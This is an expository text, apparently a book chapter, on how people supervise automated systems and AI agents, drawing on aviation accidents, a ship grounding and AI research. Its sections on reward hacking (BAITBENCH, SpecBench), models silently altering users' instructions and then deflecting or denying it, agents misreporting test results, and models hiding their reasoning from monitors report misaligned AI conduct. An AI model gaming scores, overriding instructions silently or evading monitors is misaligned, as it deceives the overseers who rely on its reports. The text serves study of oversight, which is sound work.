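She can more easily say what would satisfy her. If she asks for at most 20 minutes and at most 4 percent risk, only plan B qualifies. Sheridan called settling for a good enough result "satisficing", a term he took from the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon. He also described a computer aid by Wierzbicki and colleagues that helps when no plan is good enough. The user names a result she would like, which improvements she would welcome, and roughly how much each matters. The computer uses these to find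 the best achievable result, and she then adjusts her request.

For example, she might ask for 12 minutes and 2 percent, which no plan achieves. If she treats a percentage point as roughly equal to five minutes, plan A misses her target by the equivalent of 30 minutes, B by 8 and D by 28. The computer only shows her plans that the arm can carry out, and it starts with B because B is closest to her target. She may accept it, or ask what she could get if she allowed 45 minutes, and then discover that she prefers D.

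Sheridan argued that people usually don't know what they want until they see what they can have. So a goal written at the start is a first draft, however carefully the supervisor words it. The goal may also have to satisfy other people, such as her boss or a regulator, whose wishes she knows even less precisely than her own.

### A reward function is a command

Many AI systems learn by trying actions and repeating those that earn a higher score from a formula called the reward function. The reward function works as a command, because the designer uses it to state a goal and leaves the machine to find the means. Whitney also guided a machine with numbers when he assigned costs to moving, opening and grasping, but his computer chose among a few commands whose effects he had listed. A learning system can find methods its designer never considered.

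Suppose a robot arm earns one point whenever a rock drops into a box. Its designer wants a full box, so the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The arm can earn points faster by lifting a rock out of the box and dropping it back in, which takes one minute, than by fetching a new rock, which takes ten.

| What the arm does for an hour | Points | Rocks in the box |
|---|---|---|
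| Fetches new rocks | 6 | 6 |
| Fetches one rock, then keeps dropping it in again | 51 | 1 |

If the arm can't reach into the box, the proxy works perfectly, because the arm can score only by fetching rocks. A more capable arm could take rocks out of the box and drop them back in for more points. The designer can remove the benefit by subtracting a point for each rock that leaves the box, but an arm strong enough to crack rocks could then drop in the pieces and collect a point for each. Each repair, like a failsafe device, deals with a problem the designer has already noticed.

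Researchers call this reward hacking, whether it happens during training or when an agent pursues a score someone gives it in a task.

### Agents that satisfied the letter of a task

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted such shortcuts in three data analysis tasks to find out how often agents take them when they don't have to. Each agent received training data and a public test, and had to write a program that predicted the test answers as accurately as possible. The researchers also kept a hidden test, on which the shortcut was useless.

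In one task, several rows of data could come from the same source, such as one device, and the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test. The intended method was to learn how the measurements relate to the answer. The shortcut was to look up the source's average answer in the training data, which raised the public score but failed on the hidden test, where all the sources were new. In a second task, the training data contained near copies of the test rows. In the third, the answers were coin flips, so a program could only achieve about 50 percent accuracy without a shortcut.

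Seven agents did 180 runs each. In half of the runs, the agents were prompted only to get the best score. In the other half, they were also warned against shortcuts of this kind. Two language models judged whether each final program relied on reward hacking. The table shows the average share of runs they judged to be hacks.

| Model | Asked for the best score | Also warned against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
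| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

When the prompt didn't warn against the shortcut, an agent that took it arguably did what the prompt asked, which is the failure Wiener described. An agent that took it despite the warning also broke a stated rule. The warning made a large difference only for GPT-5.4. Kimi's figures are low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

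The hacking rate also varied by task, from 82.5 percent with shared sources to 16.3 percent with coin flips, so the overall average is a poor guide to how often agents would cheat in other work. The judgments seem sound, because a third model from an unrelated family gave a similar total and the programs judged to be hacks did far worse on the hidden test than on the public one. The companies have since released newer models.

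In the runs that both judges considered hacks, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88 percent of the time. Asking an agent to assess the validity of each experiment as it went along didn't help, since 56.3 percent of those runs were hacks, compared with 55.6 percent without the request. So the agents could often tell what a researcher would want but pursued the score anyway, and misunderstanding was not the main reason they failed.

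Programmers face a similar problem when they use automatic tests to judge code they have no time to read. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Each came with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test would join, group and filter them in one query. The measure was

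gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

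Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That is too broad, because an agent that isn't gaming the tests may still fail to make the parts of a large system work together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which also fits this explanation. In either case, the visible tests overstate the program's quality to the developer.

More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it grew, so frequent correction isn't always enough. The agents repeatedly corrected their programs using the visible tests, with no feedback from a person who knew what the programs were for.

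### Treating instructions as evidence

Instead of taking the stated goal as final, a machine can treat it as evidence of what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, worked this out for reward functions in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. Their machine reasons backward from the score to the goal that the designer probably had in mind:

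P(goal | score) ∝ P(score | goal, test conditions) × P(goal)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a designer with this goal, thinking of these test conditions, would have written this score. The second is how plausible the goal was beforehand.

Suppose a designer tests a rover on rock and gravel, and sets a penalty of 1 point for each meter of rock and 3 for each meter of gravel. She never thinks of sand, so sand has no penalty. On Mars, the rover can take a 30-meter detour over rock, for a penalty of 30 points, or cross 10 meters of rock and 10 of sand, for a penalty of 10. If it minimizes the penalty as written, it drives into the sand.

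Now suppose the rover starts with a 10 percent probability that the sand is dangerous, in which case crossing it would lose 1,000 points. The test field had no sand, so the designer would have written the same score whether sand was dangerous or not. Her score is therefore no evidence about sand, and the probability stays at 10 percent. The expected loss from the shortcut is 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110 points, so the rover takes the detour.

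If the test field did contain sand, the missing charge means more. Suppose a designer who knows that sand is dangerous forgets to charge for it once in 100 times, while one who knows it is harmless never charges for it. The probability of danger falls to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0011

The expected cost of the shortcut is now about 11, so the rover takes it. The same score leads to different behavior because the rover accounts for what the designer had in mind when she wrote it.

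An assistance game, which the Berkeley group had proposed a year earlier, applies this idea to everything the person does rather than to a single score. The person and the machine both aim at the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Her orders, corrections and choices are all evidence of it, and the machine has a reason to ask when an answer would be worth the interruption. This weakens Wiener's requirement that the purpose be right in advance. The machine instead needs a reasonable range of guesses about the purpose and enough caution while it is unsure.

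OpenAI now asks its models for something similar, though in words instead of probabilities. In October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. They should serve what people value, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that a new subsection covers past conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone intends.

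This doesn't allow a model to choose its own goals. OpenAI wrote in an earlier explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that benefiting humanity was the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models were to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged.

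The passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's Model Spec warn against purely literal obedience, but also against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as her decision not to send it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

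### When the machine infers the wrong goal

A machine that infers what people want may infer wrongly, and its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a machine that follows commands literally. If a literal machine deletes the wrong branches, the developer can reread her command and see why. If the machine also acts on its beliefs about her, she would have to know those beliefs too. Some of them may be impossible to correct. As Sheridan pointed out in 1984, if a model initially gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it. For example, if a rover gives zero probability to its designer caring about sand, neither her silence nor her complaints will change that estimate.

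Language models sometimes replace a person's judgment with their own. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models the same 145 business requests, all lawful and clear, such as drafting negotiated payment terms. The models could suggest changes but had to keep them separate from the draft. In 42.8 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7 percent, and the other 13 models averaged 5.8 percent. The difference was largest in legal work, human resources, healthcare and finance.

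The low average shows that a capable model doesn't have to override people silently. But a model can also score low by doing whatever it is told. The test used requests that were meant to be correct as written, so it doesn't measure how many mistaken goals the models would have caught.

Literal obedience doesn't reliably make a machine predictable either. The agents in *BAITBENCH* pursued the score they were given, and what they built would have surprised a researcher who expected a useful program. People can explain a machine's behavior by rereading its command only if the machine has few ways to carry it out.

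A machine can also infer a goal without acting on its guess. The agent with the old branches could delete the ones nothing depends on, keep the one with the customer's release, and tell the developer why. If it has misjudged what she wants, she can delete that branch with one more command, whereas she might never recover it if the agent took her instruction literally and deleted it.

This works only if the agent tells her. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of their silent changes, they admitted in 75.4 percent of cases that they had substituted their own judgment. In 20 percent they deflected, denied the change or kept their caveats. So a user could have learned of most of the changes by asking, but only if she had first noticed that the draft differed from her instructions.

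## How the machine reports what it is doing

A supervisor can correct only the problems she knows about, and if the machine is distant or fast, she learns about nearly all of them from its reports.

### What a supervisor needs to know

Suppose the lunar arm is carrying a rock when its supervisor looks up from another job. To decide whether to leave the arm alone, she needs four kinds of information.

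| What she needs | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | The hand is closed around a rock, 20 centimeters above the ground | She assumes that the arm has grasped the rock when it has missed |
| Active goal | The arm is taking the rock to the left-hand box | She wanted the right-hand box, and the movement looks correct for either |
| Next step | The hand will pass behind the camera mast for eight seconds | She takes the empty picture for a fault and stops the arm |
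| Distance from its limits | The shoulder motor is at 85 percent of its maximum force, and rising | The arm drops the rock without warning |

Pilots of automated airplanes ask what the automation is doing now, why it is doing that, and what it will do next.

The arm's raw data contain most of the answers, but a supervisor who sees only joint angles and motor currents has to know the motor's limit, remember the current from a minute ago and work out the trend herself. In the opening chapter of *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, David Woods calls this problem data overload. Computers can collect and transmit far more data than before, while people's ability to interpret it has hardly changed. A screen also shows only a small part of the data at a time, so the reading that matters may be on a page nobody has opened.

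The distance from a limit is especially easy to miss because a good control loop hides it. Let d be the force pushing an airplane off course, and u the correction the autopilot applies. The airplane flies straight as long as

u = −d

which is possible until d reaches U, the largest correction the autopilot can make. If d grows steadily at a rate r, the airplane stays on course for a time U/r and then leaves it with no correction in reserve. With U = 10 and r = 0.5 per minute, that takes 20 minutes. The compass reads the same after one minute as after 19. A display of the correction would show 5 percent of the limit in use after one minute and 95 percent after 19, when the crew has a minute left.

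### Norman's argument about feedback

In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The airplane rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman discusses the case in a paper that the Royal Society published in 1990 (Norman (1989), *The "Problem" of Automation*). He thought that poor feedback had taken the crew out of the control loop. Critics often blamed too much automation for taking people out of the loop in such accidents.

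His evidence includes an accident that didn't involve automation. In 1979 a commuter airplane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no reply. But the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever replied, so his silence didn't seem unusual. When captains in a United Airlines simulator study pretended to be subtly incapacitated, a quarter of the airplanes hit the ground.

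Norman also asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The captain is not flying the plane in either case, but a first officer who has to turn the wheel further and further will probably mention it, and the captain will then look for the reason.

The autopilot of the time gave a similar but wordless sign by turning the same wheel that the pilots used. In a 1987 incident, the crew did not notice that the wheel had turned until after the second officer had spotted an odd fuel reading and gone to look at the wing, where fuel was pouring out. When Norman took part in an informal repeat in a simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, although this time he had read the incident report.

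According to Norman, designers leave out feedback because the automation works without it. He didn't think more alarms would help, because each is typically triggered by one instrument passing one threshold, and together they produce a lot of noise. He wanted feedback closer to the running conversation of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build this in general. A program that reports an unusual wheel position is easy to write, but it won't help when the next problem shows up somewhere else.

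The Cape Cod accident supports the claim that poor feedback is dangerous by itself. It doesn't show that good feedback would remove automation's other drawbacks, such as the loss of manual skill, which Norman also mentions. He planned a formal experiment to compare the autopilot with the first officer, but in this paper he bases the comparison on what a first officer would probably say. His conclusion was less favorable to automation than the paper's title suggests. He thought the autopilots of 1989 had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence, and that designers should make them either more intelligent or less.

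### The same digits in two modes

A mode is a machine setting that changes what a command or display means. A supervisor who is wrong about the mode can read a display correctly and still misunderstand it.

On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on a night approach to Strasbourg. The accident killed 87 of the 96 people on board, according to the Commission d'Enquête's official report, *Accident survenu le 20 janvier 1992 près du Mont Sainte-Odile*. The captain had flown more than 8,800 hours, but only 162 on the A320.

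The autopilot could control a descent by its angle or by its vertical speed. The pilot set both with the same knob and read both in the same window, and a button switched between the two modes. The table uses figures from *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, and from the Aviation Safety Network, which gives the vertical speed that matches the intended angle.

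| Mode | Display in 1992 | Result | Display after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | Descent at 3.3 degrees, about 800 feet per minute | −3.3 |
| Vertical speed | −33 | Descent at 3,300 feet per minute | −3300 |

The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the airplane descended at 3,300 feet per minute. It started from 5,000 feet and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, at an elevation of 2,620 feet. At the intended angle, it would have lost only about 600 feet in that time and would still have been well above the mountain.

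The investigators couldn't prove that the pilots had mistaken the mode or set the wrong value, but they thought it quite probable. They thought it very improbable that the control unit had malfunctioned. They also criticized the crew's poor communication and lack of cross-checking. Air Inter had not yet fitted its A320s with a system that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. It had rejected an early version after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms.

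The window showed the active mode in small letters near the number. A certification rule required such an indication and specified that the position of a button was not enough. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission of Investigation nevertheless found the display inadequate. A pilot who glanced at it could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing, because he had to look straight at the small letters and decode them. The navigation screen showed the airplane's horizontal position on a map but did not similarly show its descent or the high ground below.

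As with the letter R at Cali, a pilot had been able to look at his entry and see what he expected. The commission recommended a display whose values couldn't be mistaken for those of the other mode, and Airbus's later four-digit version achieves this for the number in the window. The commission also wanted the target value to appear on the main flight display, where pilots were supposed to check the result of their commands.

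### What pilots noticed in a simulator

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, reproduced this mistake at MIT with 12 airline pilots. They told the pilots that the experiment was a test of a transparent display for landing in poor visibility. On the fourth approach, each pilot asked for a descent of 3.2 degrees, but the experimenter, acting as copilot, selected 3,200 feet per minute.

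One pilot noticed at once and had the mode corrected, and another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over after losing 2,800 feet, roughly 500 feet above the ground, and four crashed. A loss of 2,800 feet would have been fatal at Strasbourg.

All 12 commented on the steep descent, so the machine had conveyed its present state, but they did not know the reason for it. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, and some thought the airplane needed this extreme descent to hold the angle they had requested. They compared the vertical speed with what was normal for an approach and hardly used the letters that indicated the mode. Only two noticed those letters, after they had already acted.

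The pilots had never flown an A320, and they had no real copilot to catch the error, so trained crews would probably do better. Johnson and Pritchett also had too few participants to compare experienced pilots with less experienced ones. But the experiment shows how pilots can stay wrong about the mode even when the readings are correct. These pilots interpreted the readings to fit the command they thought they had given.

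An autopilot can also change its mode without any command. During a climb, for example, it switches to holding its altitude when it reaches the target. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, Sarter and Woods asked pilots to describe specific incidents with the flight management system, the computer that guides the airplane along its route, and observed pilots training to fly airplanes with such systems. Training taught the pilots enough to use the computer in standard situations, but they were still surprised when it changed modes by itself, either because it had reached a target or to protect the airplane.

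The incidents pilots choose to describe show what kinds of surprises occur, but not how often. AeroSafety World (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes on a main flight display that briefly draws a green box around each new mode. This suggests that mode changes need a more noticeable signal, or that the display should show what the airplane will do differently as a result.

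### A failure that looked like normal operation

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on June 10, 1995, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

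About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the connection to its satellite antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position and its measured speed and heading. This method could not account for wind and currents pushing the ship sideways. A drift of about half a knot is enough to cause an error of 17 miles by the following evening.

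The receiver produced four signals that something had changed.

| Signal | What came of it |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps | It ended after one second |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about 3 inches high | The officers knew what they meant, but none noticed them before the grounding |
| A mark in the data that the position was invalid | The autopilot's program didn't check for it |
| A switch for an external alarm | Nobody had connected an alarm |

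The third signal failed, even though each device worked as its designers intended, because two manufacturers had read the same technical standard differently. The receiver's designers had it keep labeling its output as GPS data when it had no satellites, but mark that data invalid. The autopilot's designers assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blanks or stop transmitting.

The autopilot did have an alarm for bad positions. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud warning if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 meters. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and heading:

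receiver's position = last position + measured movement

autopilot's position = last position + measured movement

actual position = last position + measured movement + drift

The first two agree no matter how large the drift becomes, so the alarm did not sound. The radar map also used the receiver's position and showed the ship within 200 meters of its planned track. When the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the expected time and place, he took it for the one marking the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes.

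When the satellite signal had been poor on earlier voyages, the map had jumped around and the alarm had usually sounded. The officers had learned to recognize bad position data by these signs, so when neither appeared this time, they were more easily convinced that the data was good.

The ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The autopilot could use either system but couldn't compare them. At a steady drift of half a knot, an alarm set to go off when the two positions differed by two miles would have sounded after about four hours. The officers could have compared the positions themselves, but the NTSB found that they hadn't done so properly. It blamed their overreliance on the automation, their lack of training, the design of the system, and the second officer's failure to act on several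 signs that the ship was off course.

A better report would have kept showing the failure. The receiver could have shown how long ago it last had a satellite position, and the map could have drawn a circle of possible positions that grew by the hour. An officer who saw the circle reach the shoals would have known to check, even if he had missed the chirps a day earlier.

### Do reasons and predictions help?

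Researchers have tested reports that also explain a machine's recommendations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct simulated uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended a plan and an alternative. In three of the eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants saw the plan alone, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons and its predicted outcome, including the uncertainty.

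Participants made better decisions and trusted the software more as its reports included more information. Their workload and response times didn't rise. Some of the good decisions were to reject a bad plan, so the extra trust can't have been simple obedience.

More explanation can also lead people to make worse decisions. In a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while a program suggested changes to the route, about a third of which were wrong. Participants who saw the program's reasons were better at rejecting its bad suggestions than those who saw none. When the program gave still more detail, performance fell and people again accepted too many bad suggestions.

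*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found a similar drawback in experiments with 3,800 people. In one task, participants estimated apartment prices with a statistical model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple model's workings could better predict its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. They were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, probably because they had too much to look at.

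These experiments are evidence against the assumption that a fuller report is always safer. In the apartment task, participants were better at catching an absurd price when they saw only the price and the facts about the apartment. But the experiments used different tasks, and two of them used programs that were wrong far more often than most autopilots, so they don't establish how much explanation is best in general.

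### Reports that a model writes

An AI agent can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which brings it closer to Norman's talkative first officer than any machine available in 1989. But its summary is generated text, whereas the number in the A320's window came directly from the autopilot's setting. Every statement in the summary can be true even if it omits the most important decision. For example, a coding agent may write "all tests pass" without mentioning that it changed one of the tests.

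Jang and Sundar's position paper *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), which reports no experiment, argues that agents need less routine conversation with their users but should explain more. Jang and Sundar want agents to report what they did and why, what they are unsure of, and how several agents divided the work and settled disagreements. They also want agents to show the plan before starting work, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding early. They warn against showing too much, since ChatGPT's agent mode displays so many steps as it works that users may give up on checking them.

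A second model can search an agent's work for decisions the user should know about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well such monitors do this in software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's description, 484 in all. The monitor has to find the behavior in the code that the description no longer specifies.
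- **SilentSwap** leaves the description intact but changes five behaviors in the code. The program still passes its existing tests. For example, a score that should count only exact matches might now accept answers with a similar meaning.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees the session only up to the objection and has to identify the decision that needed checking.

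For the missing requirements, the score combines precision, the share of the monitor's findings that are right, with recall, the share of the missing requirements that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a description lacks five requirements and the monitor lists eight, three of them correct, precision is 3/8, recall is 3/5, and F1 is about 0.46. For the other two parts, the table shows how well the monitor's answers described the changed behavior and how closely its finding matched the decision the user objected to. Two language models judged the answers. All scores run from 0 to 1.

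Sun and colleagues also tried organizing the material first. Their program sorts a session into what the user asked, what the agent did and what it answered. It also groups related activities and links each to the original record. It organizes code in a similar way. In each cell, the first score is for the original material and the second is for the organized version.

| Monitor | Missing requirements | Changed behavior | Decision the user objected to |
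|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.26 → 0.28 |

Organizing the material usually improved the eight models' scores, though seldom by much, and a few scores fell slightly. Even with this help, no model scored above 0.52 at identifying the decisions that users had objected to. Like people, models can miss relevant information in the records they are given, especially when the records are long. Three of the monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence an average of 67 percent of the time in the shortest third of the sessions, compared with 42 percent in the longest third.

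The benchmark measures how well monitors find undisclosed or questionable decisions, not how often agents leave such decisions out of their reports. All of its real sessions contain a decision that a user objected to. In ordinary use, many sessions would contain nothing to find, so a monitor's false alarms would matter more.

Sun and colleagues also added their review tool to the coding agent Codex for five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent's check of an online service had passed only because it reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. Five selected cases can show how such a tool works but not how reliable it is.

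Adding agents to check the work may give less protection than it seems to. Jang and Sundar point out that users may take agreement among agents as a sign of quality even when the agents share assumptions. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver and autopilot agreed for more than a day because they used the same measurements. Two agents that use the same model or summary may agree for a similar reason. A test on the live service would be better evidence than another agent's review of the stored response.

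### Reasoning as a source of information

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act or answer. This reasoning can reveal more than the final summary, because the model uses it to work through the task. The agents in *BAITBENCH* often named the shortcut they were about to exploit, so someone reading their reasoning could have caught them. Visible reasoning is similar in this way to the control wheel in Norman's examples, which turned because the autopilot was using it to control the plane.

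A model's written reasoning is useful as a report only while the model needs to write it down and doesn't adapt it for the reader. Both conditions are weakening. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. If so, developers may lose some of this information simply by making better models.

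Another approach is to read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing its text. These numbers are even less useful to a supervisor than a column of motor currents, so researchers train tools to translate them into words. In Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team says this translation is increasingly practical, while a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The translation is also generated text, and it can be wrong even when the model has hidden nothing. The UK institute likewise concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

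## How a supervisor watches, and why attention fails

A developer who has given an agent an afternoon's work could watch every step, but then she may save little time by delegating it. If she doesn't check until five o'clock, she may find that the agent went wrong at one. Engineers were calculating how often a supervisor should check a machine long before AI agents existed.

### How often to look

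*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) treats watching as a series of samples. Each time the supervisor looks, she resets the controls to suit what she sees. As the process drifts and her information goes out of date, the settings fit less and less well. Looking again lets her correct them, but it takes time she could spend on something else. Sheridan's procedure finds the interval with the highest overall value by estimating what a look is worth before she takes it, much as one calculates what a question is worth to an agent.

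A simpler model, which is only an illustration and not Sheridan's own, shows how the costs balance. Let c be the cost of one look, r the number of failures per hour, and L the loss for each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. If she looks every T hours, she pays for 1/T looks per hour. A failure is equally likely to happen at any moment between two looks, so on average it lasts for half the interval before she finds it. Together that makes

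cost per hour = c/T + rLT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(rL))

Suppose a look takes one minute, the agent fails 0.2 times an hour, and all its work after a failure is wasted, so L is 60 minutes per hour. Then T is √(2/12) ≈ 0.41 hours, or about 24 minutes.

| Time between looks | Minutes per hour spent looking | Minutes per hour lost to failures | Total |
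|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12.0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 minutes | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 24 minutes | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 48 minutes | 1.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

The supervisor doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, since an interval half or twice as long increases the loss by only about a quarter. Looking every five minutes is as wasteful as looking every two hours.

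The square root also limits the effect of errors in r, which she rarely knows. If the agent fails four times as often as she thinks, she should look twice as often as she does, and her total loss is again about a quarter higher than it would be at the best interval. But she estimates r from the failures she finds, so if she overlooks some, the agent seems more reliable than it is and she looks less often.

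The formula also assumes that every look reveals an existing failure. If a look reveals it only half the time, she should look about every 14 minutes, and the total loss rises to 8.5 minutes per hour. This calculation still assumes that each look has an independent chance of revealing the failure. On the *Royal Majesty*, the map wrongly showed the ship on course for more than a day. The officers needed to check another source, such as the Loran-C position, because looking at the map twice as often wouldn't have helped.

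When an agent deletes a database, the damage is complete before the supervisor can look, however often she looks, so she has to check the action before it happens. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues for concentrating human attention before changes that are hard to reverse. Of the 63 public papers and documents it examined about agents and similar systems, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints were. Developers may have checkpoints that they don't describe in public.

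### Checking an agent's steps

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed model for agents that work through a list of steps. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents. Participants typically checked the final result. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

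The model assumes that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has only about a 21 percent chance of finishing 30 steps without an error. For each possible checkpoint, the program compares the time the user needs to check the work with the time she can expect to spend finding the error and redoing steps if she waits. It works backward from the last step to find the best schedule, and it can place checks closer together where the agent is more likely to fail.

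Zhou and colleagues tested scheduled checks with 48 participants. The checks reduced task completion time by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The agents were simulated, and the researchers had chosen their errors in advance. The program also told participants when to check, and they had nothing else to do at that moment. A supervisor with other work has to remember to check and still notice what is wrong.

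People sometimes look more often than they need to. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, participants had to predict the output of a randomly disturbed system, and they tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when the best strategy called for them. But they were busy making predictions, which is a different job from watching a machine that nearly always works.

### Long watches and busy operators

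In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and had to report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six during the first half hour and one in four during the second. Researchers have since found this decline in vigilance among people who monitor industrial processes or partly automated trains, or who watch computer networks for intruders.

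*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed that people miss failures when they are busy, not just when they are bored, and that they miss more when the machine is consistent. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an early account of the main experiment.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centered, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and the program corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

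For half of the participants, the program caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions. The two groups' detection rates didn't differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. After the fourth block, the group with the alternating program caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the program missed, while the other group's rate stayed low.

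In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the program's corrections. People who had worked with the consistent program then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

Surprisingly, whether the consistent program caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter, because people form a belief about an unchanging machine early and then stop testing that belief. But each condition had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed an effect of reliability as well.

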